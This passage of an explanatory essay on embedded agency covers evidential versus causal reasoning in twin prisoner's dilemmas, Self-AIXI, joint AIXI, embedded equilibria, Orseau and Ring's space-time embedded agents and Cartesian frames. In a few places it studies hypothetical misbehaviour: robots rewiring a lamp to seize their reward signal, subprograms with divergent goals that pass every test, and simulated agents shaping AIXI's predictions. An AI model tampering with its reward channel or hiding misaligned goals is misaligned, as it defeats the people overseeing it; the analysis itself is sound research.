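This also affects agents that share a signal. Suppose the scale under the basket sends both robots 0.5 per step, with 100 steps left. An anvil is about to damage the scale so that it will show half the true weight. The red robot can protect the scale by taking the blow itself. If it does, the blue robot receives 50 instead of 25, while the red robot receives nothing more and, on the death interpretation, gives up 25. The robots have received equal rewards at every step so far, yet they disagree about what the red robot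 should do. This conflict can't arise in a common-payoff game, where every agent receives a reward at every step.

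## Identical twins: agents that predict their own actions

The two robots disagreed about the anvil even though their rewards had always been equal. Conversely, two agents with conflicting rewards may still act for their common good because they run the same program and know it.

Suppose the red and blue robots are exact copies, and each must choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect.

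| Red robot | Blue robot | Red receives | Blue receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 4 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 4 | 0 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 |

This is the twin prisoner's dilemma, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis in 1979. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it would cause. The red robot's choice doesn't affect the blue robot's, so the probability *c* that the blue robot cooperates is fixed. Cooperating is then worth 3*c*, and defecting is worth 4*c* + (1 − *c*), or 3*c* + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever *c* is, so a causal reasoner always defects, and two causal reasoners receive 1 each.

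Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what the agent would expect if it learned that it had taken that action. Let *q* be the probability that the blue robot makes the same choice as the red one. Cooperating is worth 3*q*, and defecting is worth *q* + 4(1 − *q*), so the red robot cooperates if

$$3q > 4 - 3q, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad q > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

If the copies are certain to match, cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 1. If *q* is 0.9, the expected payoffs are 2.7 for cooperating and 1.3 for defecting. If *q* is one half, the other robot's choice is as likely to differ as to match, and defecting yields 1 more than cooperating, as in the causal calculation.

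AIXI can't reason evidentially. Its hypotheses take actions as inputs and assign them no probability, so taking an action never counts for or against any hypothesis. An agent can learn about the world from its own choices only if its hypotheses predict those choices. Adding such predictions removes part of the Cartesian boundary, but how much it removes depends on whether the agent keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about everything else.

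### An agent with a learned model of itself

*Self-Predictive Universal AI*, by Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, describes Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own actions to reduce wasted planning. AIXI plans all the way to its horizon, then has to plan again after each percept. Game-playing programs such as MuZero waste less effort because their developers train them to predict which action a search would recommend. Self-AIXI is an idealised agent of this kind.

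It has two mixtures, ξ over the environments it might be in and ζ over the policies it might itself be following. With *h* for the history so far, it chooses

$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a\, Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a)$$

where *Q* is the total reward it expects, with later rewards counting for less, if it takes action *a* now and afterwards behaves as ζ predicts. AIXI's formula has a maximum at every future step. This one has a single maximum, and prediction takes care of the rest.

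At first ζ predicts the agent's behaviour poorly, and each choice improves on the predicted behaviour by one step. The choices become part of the history, so ζ learns to predict them. Improving by one step on behaviour that already includes one step of improvement amounts to planning two steps ahead, and so on. In experiments, an approximation to Self-AIXI did better than an approximation to AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

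Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's under two assumptions. The first is that the class of policies contains Self-AIXI itself, which gives the agent a grain of truth about its own behaviour. They didn't construct such a class, but later work did so with reflective oracles. The second is that the agent is "sensible off-policy". This condition concerns the agent's shortfall, which is the best achievable value minus the value of its predicted behaviour. On average, the shortfall after the worst possible next action must be at most *c* times the shortfall after the agent's own next action, for some *c* less than 1/*γ*, where *γ* is the discount factor. If *γ* is 0.9, so that each step counts for 0.9 times the one before, *c* must be below about 1.11.

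Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that this comes close to assuming the conclusion, and gives the example "sink or swim". An agent on an island would like to reach a better one. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, the other island 1 and drowning 0. AIXI would jump, because it plans to make the best choice at the next step, which is to swim. Self-AIXI uses ζ to predict what it would do in the water. If ζ gives swimming a probability of 0.4, jumping is worth only 0.4, so the agent stays ashore and never finds out that it would have swum.

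Catt and colleagues conjectured that their assumption fails only for exotic classes of hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* disproves this. For any fixed number of planning steps, there is a universal machine whose simplicity prior prevents such an agent from ever converging in some computable environment, even if the agent has a grain of truth. The proof uses a version of the dogmatic prior that covers the agent's own later behaviour as well as the world's response.

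Predicting its own actions doesn't help Self-AIXI predict its twin's, because it updates ζ only on its actions and ξ only on its percepts. If it cooperates, it learns that it is a cooperative agent, but nothing about its twin.

### One distribution for actions and percepts

Wyeth and Hutter remove this separation with joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff's method to the whole history, so each hypothesis predicts actions as well as percepts. When the agent acts, hypotheses that predicted the action gain weight, and the agent uses the new weights to predict what it will perceive.

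A small example shows how this gives the agent evidence about a twin. Under one hypothesis, both robots come from a cooperative production line, and each cooperates with probability 0.9. Under the other, both come from a line where each cooperates with probability 0.1. The red robot starts with equal belief in both. If it cooperates, the probability of the cooperative line rises to 0.9, and the probability that the blue robot cooperates is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it defects, the blue robot defects with the same probability. So *q* is 0.82, and the expected value is 2.46 for cooperating and 1.54 for defecting. A causal reasoner with the same hypotheses would keep the weights at one half when considering an action, so it would value cooperating at 1.5 and defecting at 2.5. Neither robot influences the other under either hypothesis, so the link between their choices comes entirely from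 the red robot's uncertainty about which line they came from.

Joint AIXI has trouble learning because no program in its hypothesis class can compute the agent's actions. It therefore lacks a grain of truth about them, and the usual convergence theorems don't apply. To see how badly learning could fail, Wyeth and Hutter let an adversary choose the actions in a very simple environment with two actions, 0 and 1, and a reward equal to the action.

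Ordinary AIXI learns this environment whatever the actions are, because one of its programs copies actions to rewards and never loses weight. For joint AIXI, there is an infinite sequence of actions along which the combined probability of the correct rewards falls to zero. The agent never becomes permanently confident that the next reward will copy its action, although a person would see the pattern almost at once. This can happen only if no program can compute the sequence of actions. The result adapts an earlier theorem about predicting selected bits of a sequence.

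Wyeth and Hutter get a different outcome with a small change, rescaling the universal distribution's probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1. The rescaled distribution learns every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, meaning that the probability it gives to the correct next percept tends to 1, even when an adversary chooses the actions.

Together, the two theorems imply that in the copying environment, joint AIXI repeatedly leaves a substantial part of its probability unassigned to any percept. If it instead kept giving substantial probability to the wrong reward, rescaling wouldn't help. If we interpret the missing probability as the probability of death, an adversary can repeatedly make joint AIXI expect that it may well die right after acting.

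Nobody knows whether Joint AIXI, which chooses its own actions, would ever choose the sequence that defeats it. Nobody has proved that the rescaled version learns environments that involve chance, and Wyeth and Hutter think it probably doesn't. They also have no bounds on how fast it learns. Even an agent that predicts its actual history well may still choose badly, because its choices also depend on its predictions about the actions it doesn't take.

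### Hypotheses that contain the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* keeps the joint distribution but enlarges the hypothesis class to include worlds that contain such agents. Each hypothesis, called a universe, describes the agent and everything else together. Either a reflective oracle or the paper's own reflective universal inductor can provide this class. The inductor answers questions only about the mixture's own predictions, and it doesn't assign arbitrary outputs to programs that never halt. But all agents that use it must have the same prior. Each may also ask only a limited number of questions per action, so it can look only finitely far ahead, though this distance may grow over time.

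The paper works through a case in which two such agents discover that they are twins. They play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each starts with a probability α that the other follows exactly its own policy, and 1 − α that the other's policy is a separate draw from the same prior. Let *m* be the share of policies, by weight, that would have produced the play so far. One shared policy fits the play with probability *m*, while two separate draws both fit with probability *m*². By Bayes' rule, the probability that the other agent is a copy is

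$$p = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,m}$$

With the payoffs in the table, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 against a separate agent and raises it by 2 against a copy, so the agents cooperate when 2*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* exceeds one third. With the paper's payoffs, which reward mutual cooperation less, *p* must exceed one half. Suppose α is 5%, and each round of mutual defection is consistent with half of the remaining policies.

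| Rounds of mutual defection | *m* | Probability of a copy | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | Defect |
| 1 | 1/2 | 10% | Defect |
| 2 | 1/4 | 17% | Defect |
| 3 | 1/8 | 30% | Defect |
| 4 | 1/16 | 46% | Cooperate |

Both agents have the same prior and break ties in the same way, so they switch to cooperating in the same round. After that, *m* can only fall and *p* can only rise, and they cooperate forever. They exchange no messages, and neither sees the other cooperate before they switch.

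This doesn't happen with every prior. Policies that defect forever fit every round of mutual defection, so *m* never falls below their share. If they hold 20% of the weight, *p* never exceeds 21%, and the twins go on defecting.

### Equilibria for agents that resemble each other

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its policy while the others' policies stay fixed. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma isn't a Nash equilibrium, because either agent would gain by defecting. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* replaces this definition of equilibrium with two others.

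In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about what its actions are evidence for, and those beliefs must agree with what actually happens. Suppose each twin believes that both cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. However small ε is, a twin that defected would conclude that the other had defected too. Each twin therefore expects a payoff of 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. In the limit as ε goes to zero, each twin believes that both always cooperate, which agrees with what they do.

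An embedded equilibrium is stricter because all the agents must use the same rule for predicting what would follow from an action that none of them takes, and that rule must be consistent with the real similarities between them, such as the fact that twins match.

Both differ from an older idea, the correlated equilibrium, in which agents coordinate through signals, as drivers do with traffic lights. A driver who considers running a red light doesn't expect this to change what the other drivers do, whereas a twin who considers defecting expects the other twin to defect too.

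The convergence theorem covers repeated games in which the agents know their own payoffs and see each other's actions. The agents' beliefs must contain a grain of truth and give every finite history a positive probability, because an agent can't make predictions after an action it thought impossible. Then, for every ε > 0, the agents play an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium from some time on, with probability greater than 1 − ε. In such an equilibrium, their beliefs are within ε of the truth. If they all use the same mixture, their behaviour also approaches that of an approximate embedded equilibrium.

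This result is weaker than it may appear, because mutual defection is also a subjective embedded equilibrium, as the example of the twins with the less favourable prior shows. In the general setting, where agents learn their rewards from percepts, the paper proves that any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium under some beliefs. Dogmatic beliefs like those that kept the robots at market B are enough. We can therefore predict little from the theorem about what such agents will do without specifying their prior.

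### Why a simple world might contain twins

The paper argues for a prior that gives significant weight to worlds with twins. A program for a world with two different agents, each 1,000 bits long, needs about 2,000 bits for the agents alone. If the agents are identical, the program needs 1,000 bits and a short instruction to use them twice. A simplicity prior therefore gives the world with twins far more weight than the world with those two different agents.

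To measure this, the paper compares the weight of a universe with the weight it would have if the agent's policy π and its environment ν were independent:

$$S = \log \frac{w(\pi, \nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

*S* is zero if knowing the agent's policy tells us nothing about its environment. The paper proves that Solomonoff's prior never makes the two independent, whichever universal machine defines simplicity, and that *S* has no upper limit. The proof builds an agent and an environment around the same long subroutine. One program can store the subroutine once for both, so a longer subroutine saves more code. These pairs are contrived, but a second theorem extends the result to programs that share parts less artificially, as long as an observer could recover the shared parts from the programs' behaviour.

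Taking resemblance into account also improves prediction. Averaged over the prior, an agent that does this never predicts worse than one that has the same beliefs about itself and about its environment but treats the two as independent. But it may learn more slowly in a world where the agents are less alike than its prior suggests.

The argument supports less cooperation than it first appears to. It compares twins with one specific pair of different agents, but the other agent could be running any of about 2^1000 programs of the same length. Each of these has less prior weight than a twin, though together they make up most of the difference. The prior probability of a twin is therefore closer to 2^(−*c*), where *c* is the length of the instruction to reuse the code. If that instruction takes 10 bits, α is about one in a thousand. In the table's example, the agents would then defect nine times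 before cooperating.

But they would do so only if *m* could fall that far, and "always defect" is a very short program. If it takes 8 bits, it alone keeps *m* above 1/256, and the probability of a copy never exceeds about 20%. Simplicity favours simple defectors as well as twins, and which effect is stronger depends on a few bits in the choice of universal machine. Twins that have read each other's code don't have this problem, because they start with α close to 1.

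### Evidence and influence

A causal decision theorist would answer that the blue robot makes its choice in another room, and nothing the red robot does can change it. Whatever the blue robot does, the red robot gets one point less by cooperating. On this view, evidential reasoners may end up with more points, but only because they are lucky enough to face twins who cooperate.

The embedded agents don't disagree about causes, since in every universe they consider for a repeated game, the players choose independently once the history is given. But an agent's action does change its belief about which universe it is in. The paper describes its agents as acting as if their actions decided which universe they are in, and this is close to what the critics object to.

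The critics are clearly right in some cases. Suppose half of all robots have failing motors. On any given day, 90% of the robots with failing motors rest, and 10% of the healthy ones do. A failing motor lowers a robot's utility by 10, resting raises it by 1, and resting doesn't harm the motor. A robot that applies these statistics to itself expects 1 − 9 = −8 if it rests and −1 if it works. It therefore works to avoid evidence that its motor is failing, even though resting would make it better off by 1 whatever the state of its motor.

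A defender of evidential reasoning can reply that the robot has used the wrong statistics. If it chooses by calculation and the state of its motor doesn't enter the calculation, its choice contains no information about the motor, and a good model of itself would reflect this. Twins' choices, however, share the same calculation. This reply is strong for exact copies with the same inputs, since one program can't return two different answers to the same question. It gets weaker as the agents become less alike, because the agent must then estimate how similar they are.

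Experience can't always correct that estimate. Two unrelated agents might both cooperate, each believing that if it defected, the other would too. Their beliefs match everything they observe, but either could get 4 by defecting. An impostor could also cooperate just long enough to pass for a twin and then defect. In the repeated game above, this works only once, because a single mismatch rules out the hypothesis of an exact copy. The victim gets 0 in that round instead of the 1 it would have got by defecting.

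It is also hard to tell from outside which way an agent reasons. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes an agent that has no model of itself but gives some probability to an environment that copies its action. This agent can learn to cooperate with its twin much as the others do, but it falsely believes that its cooperation causes the twin's. In the general setting, the two kinds of agent have the same possible subjective equilibria. The paper argues for the evidential account because a world with twins is simple, whereas a rule that the world copies one's actions looks ad hoc. It also notes that the evidential calculation suits present-day AI models, which estimate what usually follows what and can't easily represent an intervention.

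### An agent that doesn't count on its later self

Wyeth is interested in self-prediction mainly for another reason: an agent may not control its later actions. He considers a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to such a room, each time planning to behave properly once inside.

His proposal is called "AEDT w.r.t. rOSI", short for action evidential decision theory with respect to reflective-oracle Solomonoff induction. The agent applies Solomonoff's method to the joint sequence of actions and percepts, as joint AIXI does, but its hypotheses are machines with a reflective oracle, so they include the agent itself. Like Self-AIXI, it optimises only its present action and predicts the later ones. After a few bad experiences, it predicts that it will misbehave in the room, and it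 stays out if misbehaving there would leave it worse off.

Wyeth's earlier remedy for tampering, in which AIXI recalculates what it would have chosen at each past step, works better in one case, when a fault always swaps the actions L and R. The recalculating agent can learn to pick R when it wants L. The new agent treats the action on record as its own, so when it wants the result of L it picks L, and the fault changes the action to R. Wyeth finds this acceptable because, in Wyeth's view, a decision theory should recommend the action an agent wants to end up taking.

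He also plays down the difference between separate and joint beliefs. He argues that with reflective oracles, Self-AIXI's pair of mixtures and the joint mixture give every history the same probability up to a constant factor. Self-AIXI can therefore learn that it is embedded, and the new agent can learn that it isn't. This is compatible with the claim that joint beliefs lead to new equilibria. The constant factor stops mattering for predictions along a long history, but it may be a thousand, which is enough to change what an agent expects to follow from an action it has never taken, and the twins' choice depends on such an expectation.

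An agent that gives up control of its later actions faces the sink-or-swim problem again. Wyeth tried to show that an agent almost certain it will keep choosing by its present rule would be nearly optimal in a deterministic environment. He later marked the theorem as broken because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take, and he doubts the theorem is true as stated. An agent that plans every later step itself would jump into the water, but it couldn't account for the chance that radiation makes it sink. He suspects that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable.

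Another open problem is what happens when such an agent reads its own source code and becomes nearly certain of what it will do. Its mixture gives every finite history a nonzero probability, so it can always work out what to expect from the other action. But that expectation depends on very unlikely hypotheses, and nobody has studied which ones. Wyeth adds that cooperation between copies would probably need a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle, which he hasn't investigated either.

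Some researchers would go further and use updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it received any evidence. Suppose an anvil is about to damage the scale that rewards both robots. Each will get 10 over its remaining life unless the robot standing nearer takes the blow, in which case that robot gets 0 and the other gets 50. Before either knows where it will stand, a policy of taking the blow when nearer gives each an average of 25, compared with 10 for stepping aside. Once the red robot knows that it is nearer, it can infer that the blue robot would have made the same choice in its place, but this doesn't change the rewards it is comparing. It therefore chooses 10 over 0 and steps aside, whereas an updateless robot would take the blow.

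Wyeth has doubts about the updateless approach. In the form he discusses, it requires an agent to assign probabilities to the results of computations it hasn't finished. He reports that the best current methods can beat every heuristic that runs in polynomial time, but take exponential time. He expects a satisfactory method to be hard to find, because finding one seems to require working through much of computational complexity theory.

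### Rewards on the same tape as actions

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a universe writes actions and percepts in turn on a single tape, so one program generates both the agent's choices and its rewards. The agent still receives each reward in a percept and maximises the total reward it receives. The only exception is the repeated games, where each agent sees everyone's actions and calculates its own reward from a function it already knows.

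The twins cooperate even though they don't share a reward in a way that would remove their conflict of interest. When their choices differ, one receives 4 and the other 0. They cooperate because their choices match, so an agent that didn't care about its twin would have just as much reason to cooperate.

Matching can also help a team that does share a reward. The two robots with the crate had to choose between markets with rewards of 1 and 0.6, and they could get stuck at the worse one. If each robot expects the other to match its choice with probability *q*, the expected reward is *q* at the better market and 0.6*q* at the worse one, so both go to the better market, whatever their past habits.

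Twins that always act alike are at a disadvantage when the best outcome requires different actions. Suppose two robots want the only battery, and a robot gets 1 if it alone takes the battery and 0 otherwise. The twins always get 0, while two robots that each decide by an independent coin toss average a quarter each.

Having an identical twin does not protect an agent's reward channel either. With *n* steps left, the red robot that could connect its lamp to a battery expected *n* − 1 from rewiring and *n*/2 from picking apples. Suppose its twin has its own lamp and battery. If the red robot treats its choice as evidence of what the twin will do, it expects both to rewire or both to pick, and the two values stay the same. With more than two steps left, both robots therefore rewire their lamps instead of picking apples.

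## An agent stored inside the world's own computation

The twins' hypotheses generate actions and rewards on a single tape, but the oracle that helps the twins weigh those hypotheses isn't on the tape. Orseau and Ring, who devised the delusion box, had already described an agent with no outside help. Their 2012 paper, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removes the separation between agent and world one piece at a time, until the agent is only a set of bits that the world stores and computes.

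### From the usual loop to bits on a tape

"Space-Time Embedded Intelligence" starts from the Legg–Hutter score, on which AIXI ranks highest. But a machine built to AIXI's definition would compute forever and never act. Stuart Russell's "bounded optimality" avoids this by choosing a particular computer and comparing only the policies that can run on it. At each step, the policy runs for perhaps a hundredth of a second, and if it hasn't produced an action by then, the computer takes a default one.

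Orseau and Ring combine the two ideas. Their agent is a program with limited time and memory. It outputs an action and the program that will run at the next step, so a good agent has to choose its replacement well. At this stage, nothing else can change its code.

Space embedding moves the agent's code and memory into the world. The agent only proposes its next program, and the world determines what that program actually is. Observations no longer need their own channel, because the world can write directly into the agent's memory. Such an agent could predict that engineers will give it a new sensor or faster code, which AIXI can't do even in principle. But it can no longer be guaranteed to do as well in the long run as every other agent in every world, because for every reward-seeking agent there is a world whose rules always give that agent's code a reward of 0 and any other code a reward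 of 1.

At this point, an unlimited machine outside the world still runs the agent's code. In the last stage, space-time embedding, the world itself runs it. The agent needs no separate time limit because the world determines how much computing it gets. Its actions can also now affect the device it runs on. Orseau and Ring imagine a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The machine uses this tape like any other working memory, without any "external computing device, oracle or special interface for the agent".

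### The formula, and where the utility sits

The best agent of this kind is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here π*ₜ* is the content of the agent's tape at step *t*, and π with the subscript <*t* is its content at all earlier steps. ρ gives the probability that the world turns the earlier contents into π*ₜ*. It can be a model of the real world or a universal mixture adjusted for what people already know. The utility *u* is a number between 0 and 1, and γ*ₜ* is the weight of step *t*. The first program π₁ may have at most *l̃* bits, because the best program might otherwise be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring interpret *l̃* as the number of bits programmers are prepared to write. After the first step, the agent may grow beyond this limit.

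The formula takes a maximum only once, over the agent's possible first programs, before anything happens. Every later step is a sum. The formula has no symbol for an action, an observation or a reward.

Suppose the agent is two bits long. At each step, the world keeps the first bit at 1 only if both bits were 1 before, and it resets the second bit to 0 with 10% probability. The utility is 1 whenever the first bit is 1, and three steps count equally. If the agent starts as 11, its first bit is certain to be 1 after one step, and is 1 with probability 0.9 after two steps and 0.81 after three. The agent's value is therefore (1 + 0.9 + 0.81)/3, or about 0.90.

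| First program | Value if *u* rewards a first bit of 1 | Value if *u* rewards a first bit of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The second bit protects the first, although nothing in the program 11 describes this as a goal. If we replace *u* with its opposite, as in the last column, the program behaves as before but gets a worse score. The utility is therefore not a signal to the agent. Orseau and Ring state that *u* determines which program is best, but that this program need not represent *u*.

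In this model, no reward arrives from outside the computation. The number is available only to whoever compares the programs. A designer who wants the agent to receive rewards has to build something in the world that writes them onto the agent's tape, and those numbers may differ from *u*, just as the scale's reading failed to match the apples.

The utility can also cover more than the agent. Orseau and Ring describe a world like the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, in which the first program is a small square of cells. In one version, *u* is 1 as long as a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart, so the best first program is the one whose heart is likely to last longest, and it may have to learn to dodge them. In another version, *u* is the number of cells that are on in the entire grid.

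They note that the model extends easily to several agents. One *u* could then score a world containing two robots, which avoids the problem of the robots' histories belonging to different domains. But only the judge would need to have *u*, and each robot's program might contain a different goal or no goal.

### What the model leaves undecided

Wyeth and Hutter grant that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but object that it "makes so few assumptions that we are not convinced" it is a useful theory of intelligence. The formula supports their objection, because which program is best depends entirely on ρ and *u*. If *u* counts live cells, the best first program might be a pattern that spreads across the grid without learning anything. The formula ranks finished programs without explaining how a good one works, whereas AIXI's formula at least describes a method.

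Bill Hibbard's book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) calls the framework elegant but concludes that it doesn't provide the basis for a solution. It captions its figure of the model "Space-time embedded intelligence is one with everything."

Demski and Garrabrant object instead that whoever maximises over first programs is in effect a superintelligent designer who studies reality from outside and picks an agent to put into it. This moves the Cartesian boundary from the agent to the designer. Orseau and Ring partly anticipate this objection when they write that genuine choice belongs only to whatever process sets the first program, such as the programmers, who are themselves part of the world. They also see it as a strength that their definition avoids self-reference. The best program reasons about itself only as far as this helps in its world.

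The definition seems sound as a standard for judging finished agents, but it doesn't help an agent that is already inside the world and has to decide what to do next, like Emmy in *Embedded Agency*.

### Four problems that AIXI avoids

Demski and Garrabrant describe four groups of difficulties, each of which appears when a particular assumption of AIXI fails. They stress that the groups overlap, since all four come from placing the agent inside its environment.

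**Decision theory.** Every program in AIXI's formula accepts every possible action, so AIXI can always work out what each one would lead to. An embedded agent's choice is a fact about the world, and the agent may be able to deduce it in advance. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent that knows its own code and the world's chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note. It searches for a proof of the form "if I take the 5, I get *x*, and if I take the 10, I get *y*". It takes the 5 if it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, and otherwise takes the 10.

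Let *P* be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". If *P* had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5. *P* would then be true, since logic counts an "if" statement as true when its condition is false, and the agent wouldn't have taken the $10. So a proof of *P* would make *P* true. The agent's logic can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it can therefore also prove *P*. An agent that searches long enough finds the proof and takes the $5.

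One remedy is to make the agent occasionally try each action at random, so that it learns what the action leads to. Demski and Garrabrant give a counterexample in which an agent applies for a job as a security guard and the interviewer can read its code. A single random theft might benefit the agent because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it, but an agent with a settled policy of stealing wouldn't be hired. Random trials would therefore teach the agent the wrong lesson about deliberate theft.

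**Embedded world-models.** AIXI is larger than any world it considers, and it knows everything that each of its programs would print. An embedded agent's memory is only a part of its world, so the truth may not be among its hypotheses. Suppose a small agent assumes that a fair coin lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds of the 70% hypothesis by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3. Starting from even odds, ten more heads than tails give odds of about 4,800 to 1. A fair coin will eventually produce this lead, and later an equal lead for tails, so the agent will keep switching between being nearly certain of one false hypothesis and nearly certain of the other.

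Even when a hypothesis fits into memory, the agent may not have worked out all its consequences. If a hypothesis predicts that a lamp will be lit exactly when some enormous number is prime, seeing the lamp gives the agent no evidence for or against the hypothesis until it has checked whether the number is prime.

Demski and Garrabrant conclude that embedded agents can't be ordinary Bayesians. One reader objected that reflective AIXI is Bayesian and considers worlds that contain it, so "embedded" must here include a limit on computing power. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses the word more loosely. It requires the agent's own policy to be among those the agent considers, and doesn't claim that its requirements cover every aspect of embeddedness.

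**Robust delegation.** AIXI never delegates its goal, because the same formula picks every later action and unlimited computing power leaves nothing to improve. Wyeth and Hutter see a serious limitation even in reflective AIXI, since it isn't clear how an agent with unlimited computing power would treat self-improvement. An embedded agent can rewrite its code or build a successor. It has to trust the result without being able to predict it in detail, because a successor it could predict that well would be no more capable than it is.

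Too much trust leads to what Demski and Garrabrant call the procrastination paradox. Suppose a robot wants its ladder mended some day and doesn't mind when. On Monday it trusts Tuesday's version of itself to do the job, so it picks apples. Tuesday's version trusts Wednesday's, and so on, so the ladder never gets mended. If an agent instead trusts its later selves because it trusts the conclusions of its own reasoning, Löb's theorem applies again and the agent becomes inconsistent.

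The successor also needs the right goal, and a strong optimiser will exploit small errors in it. A quantilizer, which Taylor proposed in 2015, limits this damage by choosing at random from the best fraction *f* of a trusted set of actions. If the measure of success is wrong by 0.01 on average over the whole set, it overestimates the success of an action chosen from the best tenth by at most 0.1 on average (0.01/0.1). But a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successor a quantilizer.

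**Subsystem alignment.** AIXI's prediction and planning form one expression with one goal, but an agent with limited resources has to divide its work. If a house-building agent gives the stairs to a subprogram whose only goal is to build stairs, the subprogram may use up the timber for the walls. The agent can also create a subprogram with a different goal by accident. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a search for a program that makes pizza finds one whose goal is to knead dough. This program passes every test as long as kneading leads to pizza.

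AIXI only partly escapes this problem. Some of the programs it considers contain agents, as in Christiano's example of a simulation that exploits short bridge rules, and those agents could shape the programs' predictions to influence AIXI.

### The boundary as one way to divide a world

Talk of an agent's parts or successors presupposes some way of telling the agent from everything else. In Orseau and Ring's grid, the heart may drift away from the cells where it began, and they suggest reading π*ₜ* as a window onto the world and not as the agent. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, treats the boundary itself as such a choice of window. A Cartesian frame has a set *A* of ways the agent could choose to be, a set *E* of ways the environment could be, and a rule that gives the resulting world for each pair:

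$$\cdot : A \times E \to W$$

His example is an agent that sees the weather before it decides whether to take an umbrella.

| Agent's choice | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry it | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Never carry it | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry it only in rain | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry it only in sun | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

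The frame has no input or output channels, but we can recover something like them from the table. An agent controls a fact if one row makes it true in every column and another row makes it false in every column. Here the agent controls whether it has the umbrella. An agent observes a fact if, for any two rows, some row matches the first in the columns where the fact holds and the second in the rest. Here the agent observes rain. If we delete the bottom two rows, the agent still controls whether it has the umbrella but no longer observes rain.

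We could also frame the same four worlds by counting the weather as part of the agent, which gives four rows and one column. This agent controls everything and observes nothing. A powerless bystander, with one row and four columns, observes everything and controls nothing. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* proves that in any frame with at least one column, the agent doesn't control what it observes. An agent that did could adopt the rule "if it rains, make it dry, and if it's dry, make it rain", and no world fits that rule. The argument has the same form as the one about the program *M*, which does the opposite of what an oracle predicts, except that here there is no oracle to randomise.

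Garrabrant then adds a third column, in which a meteor strikes before the agent's birth, so every row has the same entry there. The agent no longer controls whether the world contains an umbrella, because no row can guarantee it. A frame can thus include a world in which its agent never existed, whereas AIXI always makes at least a first choice and plans to go on choosing after the anvil.

Frames also help with shared rewards. The red and blue robots have different sets *A*, but their frames can use the same *W*, so a utility function on *W* has one domain for both robots, as the function *v*(*s*) of the world's state did. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in a paper also called *Cartesian Frames*, extend the idea to groups. For example, a sales department is a subagent of a corporation, and a personal assistant may be a subagent of both. They suggest asking how much a group's success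 depends on its members sharing its values.

The theory is narrower than AIXI's, though. It describes what an agent could do and leaves learning, probabilities and utilities to others. It also assumes free choice. A deterministic physics supplies only the row for what the agent actually does, so someone has to decide which alternatives count as possible.

### Simple for which machine?

The programs in AIXI's formula are strings of bits that need a machine to interpret them. *The Wrong Razor* (2026) argues that the preference for short descriptions therefore implicitly depends on a choice of code. For any finite set of hypotheses and any beliefs that give each one nonzero probability, some code gives simplicity weights within a factor of two of those beliefs.

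For example, suppose someone assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three hypotheses about the orchard and gives them codewords of 1, 3 and 4 bits. The weights are then 1/2, 1/8 and 1/16, each between half the original probability and the whole of it. Someone with the opposite beliefs can assign the same codewords in reverse order, and both people can say that they prefer the simplest hypothesis.

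The standard defence is that one universal machine can imitate another using a fixed interpreter program, so description lengths on the two machines differ by at most a constant. *Quantum AIXI* (Perrier, 2025) assumes the same for quantum computers. The defence works well for prediction over a long history, because enough data outweigh any constant, but less well for choices. The dogmatic prior stops an agent from collecting the data that would correct it, and a few bits decided whether the twins cooperated.

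AIXI's designer can stipulate *U*, but an agent stored in the world as a program runs on whatever interpreter the world provides. The program 11 protected its first bit only because of that world's rules, and under different rules the same two bits could do something else. Choosing a codebook within the theory can't determine what a program will do on hardware that other parts of the world can alter. Perrier lists the boundary between software and hardware among the standing criticisms of AIXI, separately from doubts about the simplicity prior.

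### Whether agency is still ill understood

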